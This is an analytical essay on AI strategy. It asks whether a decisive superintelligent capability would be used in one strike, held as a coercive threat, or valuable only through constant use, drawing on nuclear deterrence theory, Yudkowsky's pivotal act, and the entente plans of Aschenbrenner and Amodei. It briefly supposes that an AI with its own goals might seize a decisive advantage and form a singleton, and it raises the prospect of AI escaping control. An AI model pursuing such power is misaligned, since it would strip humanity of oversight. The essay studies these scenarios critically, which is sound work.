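# Would a Decisive Superintelligent Capability Be Used Once, Held as a Threat, or Valuable Only in Constant Use?

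## Three ways a capability can be worth having

A decisive superintelligent capability is a still hypothetical power, gained through AI far more able than people, that would let one state or group overcome all its rivals. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about how its owner would benefit. The owner might strike once and settle the contest. It might never strike, and profit from everyone else's knowledge that it could. Or the advantage might resemble an industrial one, which lasts only while the factories run. A government's view on this shapes its policy long before anybody has such a power. A rival's six-month lead is an emergency if one blow could settle everything, but hardly matters if the gains come only from decades of adoption.

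A capability has *value in one use* when using it once brings most of the benefit. It has *value in being held* when the owner gains without using it, because other people behave differently knowing that the owner could. It has *value in constant use* when the benefit grows with how much and how widely people use it, and stops when they stop. These categories fit examples outside AI fairly well.

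A government that has secretly broken a rival's cipher cannot use that ability as an open threat, because a rival who learns of it will change the cipher. The government may therefore save the secret for the battle or negotiation where it matters most, act on what it has read, and accept that the rival will probably work out why things went so badly. The secret is valuable in one use in the sense that the government can act on it visibly only once, but quietly reading the messages for years also has value.

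A missile submarine is the standard example of a capability that is valuable when held as a threat. Its crew hides at sea with nuclear missiles so that an enemy who destroyed their country would still face retaliation. If they ever fire, deterrence has failed. Even while the missiles go unused, crews have to take the submarine on patrol and shipyards have to refit it, at great expense.

Electricity has almost no value when held in reserve. A country that invented the generator but never used it would get no richer and frighten nobody. Economists call a technology that raises productivity across most of an economy a general-purpose technology, and people often put AI in this class. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) grants that the comparison with electricity is a useful entry point, but argues that it hides the danger and that nuclear, chemical and biological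 technologies are better comparisons. The answer depends largely on which analogy we choose, so it helps to know how nuclear weapons came to follow the pattern they did.

### How nuclear weapons came to be worth more unused

American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japanese cities in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Few people would have predicted this at the time, and many of those who understood the bomb best expected it to be used again. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer called it "a weapon for aggressors" and said that surprise and terror were inherent in it.

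The strategist Bernard Brodie thought this rested on an unstated assumption. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that the bomb was new more in its speed than in its violence, since TNT and incendiaries could already destroy a city, and that speed favours whoever strikes first only if the attacker has no need to fear retaliation. Otherwise the attacker gains little by destroying the enemy's cities hours or days before losing its own, and even in victory it would suffer worse physical destruction than any defeated nation in history. A good chance of retaliation, or even just the belief that there is a good chance, is enough to remove the advantage. The first task of American policy was therefore to guarantee that the country could hit back. Until then the country had kept armed forces mainly to win wars, but now, Brodie wrote, their "chief purpose must be to avert them."

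The slogan applies only if a state that uses the bomb must fear retaliation, since nothing in the physics of the bomb makes it a weapon to hold. Brodie said that the bomb would encourage aggression if a state could use it without fear of substantial retaliation in kind, and that an attacker with a monopoly would have the least to fear. He expected the American monopoly to be short-lived, and was more alarmed by a concealed one, in which one power secretly evaded an international ban while the others kept to it.

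Strategists later called what Brodie wanted a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. The missile submarine is its purest form. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats this capability as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never entered into total war, because each could expect the other to destroy it in return if it attacked. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, notes that some theorists expect sophisticated AI to remove this capability, for example by locating and destroying all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. If they are right, Brodie's condition fails and nuclear weapons could again become weapons for aggressors.

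Twenty years after Brodie, the economist Thomas Schelling gave a more general account of why an unused weapon can be worth so much. *The Diplomacy of Violence* separates brute force from the power to hurt. A state can take what it wants by brute force if it can overcome the enemy's strength. It can also use the power to hurt to make the enemy hand the thing over, and whether that works depends on what the enemy wants and fears. Brute force has to be used to succeed, but the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve". Schelling points out that the threat of violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, though Denmark came through the war almost unharmed by European standards.

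For a threat of this sort to work, the victim has to fear the weapon, know what the threatener wants, and believe that complying will avert the harm. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to give in. The two sides' interests also can't be wholly opposed, because there must be some bargain that leaves the victim better off for yielding.

Force alone accomplishes only what needs no cooperation from the other side. In Schelling's example of an arrest, an officer can disable a man with a blow, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts until he walks. Similarly, a state with an overwhelming AI-made weapon could wreck a rival's data centres by force alone, but it could not get the rival to run an honest inspection regime for the next thirty years that way.

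In Schelling's reading, the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 worked, so far as they worked, through the threat of more. They did little to Japan's military strength, and their political target was "the survivors in Tokyo". Schelling's distinction therefore makes Hiroshima a weaker precedent for a decisive weapon used at once than it first appears. Japan was also already defenceless by August 1945, as Schelling himself says, and could not reply in kind, so the case is limited evidence for what such a weapon would achieve against an equal.

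### Deterrence and compellence

Threats can deter or compel, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Deterrence means using a threat to prevent an action. Compellence, a term Schelling adopted in *The Art of Commitment*, means using a threat to make someone do something or stop something already under way.

The Western garrison in West Berlin was a deterrent. Everyone understood what the troops would resist, and their job was to wait, indefinitely if necessary, for the other side to move. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a case of compellence, since the United States wanted the Soviet Union to remove missiles it had already begun to install. President Kennedy sent the fleet to sea, and the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its steamers whether to seek a collision.

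Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the victim can put off complying forever. The threatener often has to start doing the unpleasant thing and continue until the victim gives way, so it must choose an action it can bear to keep up. "Go back" is also a less clear demand than "stop where you are", because it leaves open how far. And the victim will wonder whether yielding once will only bring a second demand. A deterrent threat removes that worry without further assurances, because each day that nobody crosses the line and nobody shoots confirms the bargain.

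Schelling adds that a threat meant to stop something the opponent is already doing is much like a compellent threat. Demanding that a rival shut down an AI programme already in operation would therefore be harder than deterrence, even if the country making the demand thought of it as deterrence.

### The system, its products and the lead

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most valuable intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The difference may matter less for military purposes than for philosophy, because AGI is easy to copy. Mitre (2025) asked in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee from the research organisation RAND, what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers,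 each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom made explicit in 2014. How large the lead must be depends on the period. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. Schelling took it for granted that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia with its Cold War arsenal, but thought it virtually out of the question that it could conquer the country.

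Much of the confusion about how such an advantage would work arises because people use "capability" for three different things. One is the AI system, meaning the trained model and the computers that run it. Another is something the system produces, such as a weapon, a broken cipher or a plan of campaign. The third is the owner's lead over its rivals, which can shrink just because they catch up.

Distinguishing the system from its products resolves some of the disagreement about use. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superintelligence is "not merely a new weapon" but a way to speed up all later military innovation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes a national race to superintelligence, expects such a project by default to automate AI development first and then the other technologies that would yield a decisive advantage. On that path, the system runs continuously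 throughout the project, but its owner may use the resulting weapon once or never, much as a submarine can be in constant use without firing its missiles. Someone who says superintelligence is valuable only in constant use and someone who says it would be used once could both be right, if the first means the system and the second means the product.

A product that gives its owner a large military advantage may not give it a decisive lead. RAND calls a product a "wonder weapon" if it appears suddenly and gives its first owner such an advantage. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that it disables the enemy's means of striking back in cyberspace. That capability would not by itself disable a submarine's missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries in many ways while nuclear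 deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance. Only the monopoly looks like a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

Arguments for racing tend to assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it, without saying which capability would provide that advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) states this premise in order to criticise the race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists among its unanswered questions which weapons would be decisive, and whether persuasion and propaganda might be enough without any weapon.

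A small real example comes from December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The models are general-purpose systems, useful for many other things. Their products in this case are the findings. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding the methods. Anthropic had published comparable products in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, a digital signature scheme and a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

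It is much less clear how much of a lead the December findings give anyone. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It adds that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Two laboratories reached the findings independently, which suggests that a third could. The two companies also plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses. As others do the same, the findings will lose their value as a weapon, however much the models improve in the meantime.

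### Four positions

There are four positions on how the owner of a commanding lead in AI, or its rivals, would act. The first is that the owner should use its advantage once, while it lasts, to end the contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one such use, forcibly stopping all other AI programmes. The second is that the owner should hold the capability as a threat, because rivals who can see what it could do, and who are also offered tolerable terms, will give way without a fight. Hendrycks and colleagues take the third position. They expect no state to get that far, because states will threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The fourth is that advantage comes only from long and wide use, so power will go to whoever uses AI most thoroughly across an economy and its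 armed forces. Mitre reads the history of military innovation in much the same way, with the ability to adopt a technology mattering more than reaching the breakthrough first.

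## The case for one decisive act

People who expect the owner of a decisive capability to use it at once mostly think so because they doubt that anyone could keep one for long. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. One project pulls so far ahead in AI, and so quickly, that no rival can resist what it is able to do.
2. The lead won't last, because others are building the same technology and some of them will reach the same point within months or a few years.
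3. The leader can't live with what happens once they do.
4. So the leader has to turn its lead into something permanent while it still has one.

The threat the leader can't tolerate depends on who is making the argument. A defence planner is usually thinking of a hostile government with the same power. Someone worried about human extinction is thinking of a careless developer who loses control of an AI, and may not care much which country the developer is in. Both arguments for acting quickly assume that the lead will be short. A government that expected to stay ahead for fifty years could wait, and one that could tolerate an equal might learn to live with it, as the United States did after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

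### Bostrom on what a leader would do

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that a project with a decisive strategic advantage might well use it to form what he called a "singleton", a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency could be a dictator, an elected world government or an AI. A technological lead normally shrinks as other people learn, but a singleton able to stop anyone from catching up could keep its position indefinitely.

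Having such an advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, a distinction Bostrom was careful to make, as Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Bostrom thinks the likely outcome depends partly on who holds the advantage. Human governments hesitate because they dislike risk, have scruples, and struggle to get a large organisation to agree on drastic action. An AI pursuing its own goals might have none of these reasons to hold back.

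Pimpale also argues that an actor nearly certain of success has a strong incentive to take the first workable opportunity, even if a cleaner one might come later. Waiting gives competitors time to catch up, and the later opportunity may never arrive. The incentive is stronger when the actor can't see how close its rivals are.

In the nearest historical case, the country with the advantage did not strike first. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, as Pimpale recounts, the United States was far ahead in practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew the lead would not last. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

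This is decent evidence against the prediction that a leader in a closing window will strike, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. The American advantage may never have been decisive in Bostrom's sense, and Eisenhower was put off by the slaughter a strike would cause. If an AI-made capability could disable a rival's laboratories and armed forces while killing few people, that objection would lose much of its force. Whether a leader would strike therefore depends heavily on how many people the act would kill, which nobody can estimate without knowing what the act is.

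Under Pimpale's definition, an actor has a decisive advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to advance. The same weapon could therefore give one owner a decisive advantage but not another. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to use a disease that killed nearly everyone outside a chosen few, but a democracy would not be, so the disease would not give the democracy a decisive advantage.

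### Wonder weapons

RAND's version of the argument is more modest, and the effects it predicts fall short of a world government. Mitre, drawing on a February 2025 paper written with Joel Predd, lists wonder weapons as one of five problems that AGI might cause. Mitre calls the cyber version a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting a phrase that Cold War strategists used for a nuclear attack so successful that the enemy could not retaliate. Mitre expects such a weapon to upset the military balance in important regions, create proliferation risks and speed up the technological race.

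Mitre's advice is mostly about avoiding surprise. Mitre wants the government to search for pathways to a wonder weapon by giving military operators access to the most capable AI, with enough computing power to experiment properly, and to have plans ready in case China develops one first. A government could follow this advice without ever striking anyone, since it might want to know what a wonder weapon would look like mainly so that it could recognise somebody else's.

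Mitre also warns that governments' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology. This is a problem for anyone who promotes the decisive act as a strategy. If two governments both think that whoever gets a wonder weapon first will strike, each has a reason to move against the other early, even if no such weapon is possible.

A superhuman designer still needs energy, materials and physical experiments. Pimpale also reports critics who point out that a new weapon can be hard to fit into existing armed forces and may not work the first time anyone uses it in the field. An army can normally tolerate this, because engineers can fix the early models while the war goes on. But a plan that depends on one blow needs the weapon to work the first time, and a realistic trial against the actual target would give the plan away. The blow also has to leave a nuclear-armed victim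 unable to retaliate, which is a large assumption.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

The most developed argument for a single act comes from people who fear AI more than any foreign government. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term "pivotal act" for an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. By late 2021, he and his colleagues were using it more narrowly, for a good event that overturns the current strategic situation and either secures a good outcome or makes one much more likely.

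Yudkowsky wanted to keep the term's definition strict, because researchers can connect almost anything to humanity's survival if they are allowed enough steps. Work on unemployment among lorry drivers might help the economy, which might improve relations between countries, which might make an AI arms race less likely. His definition excludes work like this, which is only one small influence among many.

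A decisive act doesn't have to be violent. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a carefully limited AI makes working computer copies of fifty human researchers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies still have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and they may fail, but they have centuries to try while only months pass for the rest of the world.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, argues that such an act would be necessary because two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so a developer needs a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power to do the same damage. If all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, they would only delay the disaster, unless progress in both hardware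 and software stopped worldwide.

On this view, caution by the leading laboratory doesn't help much. If it builds only a weak system, which is safe because it is weak, a less careful competitor builds the strong one six months later. Yudkowsky compares the weak system to a sponge, which is also very safe but does nothing to stop the competitor. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them has to use it for something big enough to prevent all the others from building a version that kills everyone.

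Yudkowsky rules out a milder act, saying that "There are no pivotal weak acts". He reasons that if an act were simple enough for a weak and harmless AI, people should already be able to do it. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and would resist. The AI would therefore have to do things its makers could not have worked out, so nobody could rely on its weakness to make it safe.

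The dilemma is weaker than it sounds. Mitre's imagined million programmers would each be no cleverer than the best human programmers, but together they could do things that no existing organisation can. An act that needed only a great deal of ordinary competence might fall between what people can do now and what only a dangerous AI could do. Yudkowsky's main evidence that no such act exists is that people have looked for one and not found it.

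Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying every graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI models. *AGI Ruin* states explicitly that this is not a recommendation. Hunting down every chip in a complicated world would be needlessly hard to do safely, and Yudkowsky calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He uses it to test safety proposals by asking whether a method could make an AI trustworthy if the AI were strong enough to act on that scale. He thinks many clever proposals fail this test.

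The act also has to work the first time. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody could make repeated attempts at burning all GPUs, if only because people would notice the first one. Yudkowsky would nonetheless settle for an AGI that did this with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Those odds are terrible unless the alternative is near-certain extinction, as Yudkowsky expects, so readers who think the danger is much lower have little reason to accept them.

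### What the plan does to the people who hold it

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, criticized the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if one safe project leaves the others running, one of them will probably build something unsafe. But he doesn't think it follows that the safe project should shut the rest down by force. He argues that well before AGI, a company will probably develop surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

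Critch also objects that the intention does damage years before anyone can act on it. A laboratory planning to shut down its competitors must hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and those people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the staff grows, newcomers with different opinions start to look like possible defectors. If the group ever gets a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them.

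Staff also leave, and take their knowledge of the plan with them. Other companies then learn that this one is prepared to invade their property. They become more frightened and race harder, so the leader's plan helps to cause the recklessness that was supposed to justify it.

Critch presents no data for these arguments. The one about internal decay probably applies better to start-ups than to states, since armed forces have long prepared for attacks while managing staff turnover and secrecy. The argument about frightened rivals applies at least as well to states as to start-ups, because a government that fears an attack can do more about it than a company can.

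Critch thinks humanity should have some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build it. A commenter on the essay replied that people who favour pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading the United Nations or anyone else, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The two sides agree about much of the danger, and their main disagreement seems to be about whether evidence would persuade governments to act in time.

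### Pivotal processes

In June 2022 Critch followed up with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which accepts that the world may need to change course sharply but denies that one actor has to do it. Its example is an "AI immune system" consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it.

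Critch argues that the process would be safer, because it changes the world piece by piece, and in some respects easier, because nobody alarms others by preparing to transform the world alone. Critch concedes that the coordination problems are very hard and doesn't predict success.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI were in China or Russia.

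These are fair questions that the essay doesn't answer, but they don't make the two routes equivalent. States that build a system together can inspect one another's work and stop if it goes wrong, which the target of a surprise attack cannot do. Defenders of pivotal acts also reply that a cautious project may be less likely to cause a disaster itself without making anyone else less likely to cause one.

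The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit would rather drop the term "pivotal act". Actions come in all sizes, and Kulveit thinks that dividing them into pivotal ones and the rest hides how small changes add up and encourages people to look for heroic interventions. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe mostly by adding layers of protection throughout the system, though a heroic team might occasionally save one. Kulveit thinks the concept replaces a messy problem with one that is tidier but harder.

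Defenders of a decisive act answered that general lessons about complex systems can't show whether AGI is an exception, and that many helpful measures together may never get the world out of danger. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking where a plan is supposed to end. The power station comparison also has a weakness, because a station's operators all want it to stay safe and answer to a regulator who can close it. Competing AI developers are not yet in that position, although putting them there would be much of the purpose of a gradual process.

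### How long one blow would last

If the act disabled every advanced AI chip outside the owner's control, the engineers who know how to make chips would still be alive. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum post written after the release of GPT-5, asks what would stop people from building new chips, and criticizes the idea of a pivotal act for paying too much attention to hardware and too little to people and power structures.

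Ordinary construction times give a rough sense of the delay. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. These figures help set how fast a follower catches up in an economic model, and are not estimates of recovery from an attack. A frightened government might build faster by spending freely and waiving planning rules, but if many plants were lost at once, everyone would be competing for the same specialised machines.

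Going by these figures, if the attack spared the chip plants, the delay would be about one to five years. If it destroyed the plants too, rebuilding would take at least two and a half years. Building the slowest plant and then the slowest data centre would take twelve years, though in practice people would build them at the same time.

A leader that began two years ahead and set its rivals back another three would have five years to improve its AI, and might find it much easier to set them back again. It would probably need to do so, however, and Yudkowsky's argument implies that holding rivals back gets harder over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Inspectors who could once watch a few enormous data centres would eventually have to look for much smaller ones.

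Yudkowsky has recognised the problem. He would count destroying the existing chips as pivotal if the same operation also prevented anyone from building new networks of them, so that AGI development stayed suspended until someone chose to resume it. That would take a permanent system of detection and enforcement. Someone would have to decide what counts as a forbidden network, deal with people who disguise one, and keep control of the system when governments try to seize it. The owner would therefore be using the capability every day after the strike, even if the strike itself happened only once.

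A delay could be enough if the owner had a good use for the time. Yudkowsky's fifty copied researchers, running at ten thousand times normal speed, would each have thirty thousand years to think during a three-year pause. But if they discovered how to build a safe superintelligence, someone would still have to prevent anyone from building an unsafe one.

### From a forcible halt to a negotiated one

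Governments could also set up the surveillance by agreement. Pimpale observes that an enforceable treaty creating a joint AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defected, would give the project's collective leadership a decisive advantage without open violence.

Yudkowsky has publicly called for a halt since 2023, when *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* urged policymakers to "Shut it all down". The appeal came up at a White House press briefing. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares called for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from 2025, favours a coordinated international halt, with the technical and legal means to enforce it.

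Proposing a negotiated halt is a considerable change of emphasis from a laboratory acting alone, but it fits the 2022 argument quite closely. *AGI Ruin* dismissed voluntary restraint by the leading developers because weaker ones would catch up, but allowed an exception if hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. A negotiated halt is an attempt to meet that condition. It would need many of the same inspections as a forcible halt, and a way to deal with any country that refuses to sign.

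## The case for holding the capability as a threat

A negotiated halt needs some way to deal with a country that refuses to sign. A state or coalition with a commanding lead in AI might get that country to agree without ever using its capability to attack. The country's government would see what the leader can do, expect to lose both the race and any war, and accept the best terms it could get, including a ban on building its own AGI. The leader in this scenario already has the superior capability, unlike two states that both lack superintelligence and threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to get it.

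If the threat worked, it would be far better than a decisive act. Few or no people would die, and the plan wouldn't depend on an untested operation succeeding the first time. The leader might also get things an attack can't achieve, such as honest inspections, which require the other government to survive and cooperate.

### Bargaining from a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the plan most plainly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He illustrates a decisive lead with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition whose military technology was a few decades ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military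 advantage.

The United States would make its offer once it was clear to everybody that it was going to win. China and other adversaries would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety norms and a ban on the spread of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would have no better option. The United States would also have a reason to be generous, since a cornered rival might make a last attempt to attack or sabotage the Western project.

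A companion essay, *The Project*, sets out the terms. The leading coalition would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that joined, including non-democracies. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make commitments about how they deploy AI and accept limits on technology with both civil and military uses. Aschenbrenner compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

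*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed a similar "entente strategy" a few months later. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat, and offer a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. The worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" than to fight a stronger enemy.

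In Aschenbrenner's plan, the rival gives in because it has lost a race, and it gets one offer near the end. In Amodei's plan, the rival also sees its friends and trading partners join the other side over several years. Amodei's plan seems more promising because the rival can see how the coalition treats the countries that joined early, but it is also slower, which matters if the lead is short.

Both plans rely on the nuclear precedent, which is weaker than it looks. Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, four years after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was largely a joint American and Soviet project, and it let five states, including China, keep their weapons. The treaty shows that two rivals who already have a weapon can agree to keep it from most other countries, but nobody used it to deny the weapon to their main rival.

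### From a bargain to containment

Amodei's later essays put less weight on the rival's consent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wants democracies to be predominant in AI, but now so that they can defend themselves, contain autocracies and limit what those governments do with the technology. Containment doesn't require the rival's agreement. Amodei also doubts that authoritarian countries would stop developing AI if democracies did, writing, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." This remark is about a general slowdown and doesn't retract the 2024 bargain. But his reasons, that AI is enormously valuable and that there is no way to enforce a promise, would also matter to a rival considering that bargain.

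Amodei recommends something more modest there. For a few years, democracies would deny autocracies the chips they need to build powerful AI, and would use some of the time gained to build it more carefully themselves.

Amodei returned to the coalition in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Members would share chips, benefits and defence but keep full authority over their own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join. If it doesn't, the coalition would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay out. This new fallback requires much less of the threat, which would only have to deter attacks.

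Aschenbrenner's essays remain the main statement of the plan, though he has since gone into finance, with a $1.5 billion hedge fund built on their ideas (Goldman 2025, in *Fortune*). Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essays' forecasts in May 2026 and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. For example, the United States had loosened its export controls on chips, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected security to tighten. This doesn't refute the plan, but the plan needs a coalition to make the threat.

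The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against the national security interests of the United States, whatever one thinks of its ethics. He mainly fears that the winner would be unable to control what it had built. A government can't use a system as a threat, or promise not to use it, unless the system does what the government wants. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, also warned in November 2026 that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. A Chinese government that believed this might see an American superintelligence as a danger to both countries, and would have little reason to think that surrendering to its owner would make China safer.

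In *The Race to What?*, a reply to another of Amodei's essays, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States got an overwhelming advantage. The case for holding the capability as a threat depends almost entirely on the answer.

### What the rival would have to believe

The threat works only if the rival knows about the capability, believes the leader would use it, can do what the leader demands, and trusts that it will be rewarded for complying.

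It is hard for a rival to know how strong the leader's capability is. The leader has to reveal enough to frighten the rival, which may ruin a capability that depends on secrecy. Outsiders also misjudge technology that they haven't yet faced in battle. The United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein let the deadline pass, and the coalition then defeated his army in one of the most lopsided campaigns of the century. This makes the Gulf War an awkward example for Aschenbrenner, because the coalition's superiority won the war but the threat of it had not made Iraq withdraw.

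AI may be even harder to judge from outside than tanks and aircraft. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do. A government that can't tell how far behind it is may hold out when it ought to give in, or it may panic. In the same collection, Karl Mueller shares Mitre's worry that a mistaken belief about a rival's capability could be enough to provoke an attack.

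The rival must also believe that the leader would carry out the threat, and a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to doubt it. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. If Fearon is right, a threat to conquer China would be a bluff, and the Chinese government would know it. Aschenbrenner expects that superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, so the two disagree about whether the leader could safely carry out the threat.

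Amodei worries that an attacker might gamble that a democracy would not use its nuclear weapons, because nobody knows whether a government would use them against a swarm of drones. An AI-made capability might allow many threats of intermediate severity, worse than sanctions but well short of a nuclear attack. A threat to disable one data centre a week would be easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country, but it is less clear whether it would make a rival end a programme it thought vital.

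The rival must also be able to comply. The Soviet government could meet the demand to remove its missiles from Cuba, and American aircraft could check that it had. "Don't build AGI" is a much vaguer demand. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that civil and military uses of AI are closely mixed and often identical, so checking them would require intrusive monitoring of a state's economic and military secrets. The rival would have to open its most sensitive sites to the government threatening it. It would also have to restrain its own companies. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and other Chinese laboratory leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself.

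If the demand is vague, a rival that complies can't be sure it is safe. A government that had stopped work on AGI might still have large data centres running ordinary AI, and the leader could call these a violation whenever it liked.

### Why permanent inferiority is the hardest demand

The remaining requirement, that the rival trusts the leader to reward compliance, is the hardest to meet. When the leader makes its offer, the rival can still bargain with its own AI programme and perhaps some ability to disrupt the leader's. Complying means giving these up. The leader's AI keeps improving, so the gap widens every year, and after ten years the leader could withdraw the benefits or make a new demand and lose very little by it. The rival can foresee this, so it gives the promise less weight even if the leader is sincere.

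Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It is milder when the demand is for a single concession, because a state that withdraws from an island still has its navy the next day. A state that gives up AGI for good has to trust the leader's present government and every government after it. If the state sees a 5 percent chance each year that the leader will break its word, it should see only about a 21 percent chance that the promise will last thirty years.

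This fear has precedents. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Muammar Gaddafi abandoned Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

The United States has also had some success with demands of this kind. South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s both gave up nuclear weapons work under American pressure. But the threat was mainly that they would lose American protection, which both relied on and China does not have.

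Aschenbrenner's own argument makes the promise of noninterference harder to believe. *The Free World Must Prevail* dismisses an arms control treaty between equals because a few months' lead could be decisive, so the temptation to cheat would be too strong. It also predicts that anyone who holds superintelligence will struggle to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power", though Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitutional tradition will restrain the United States. A Chinese official reading this would probably wonder why the promise would hold despite that temptation.

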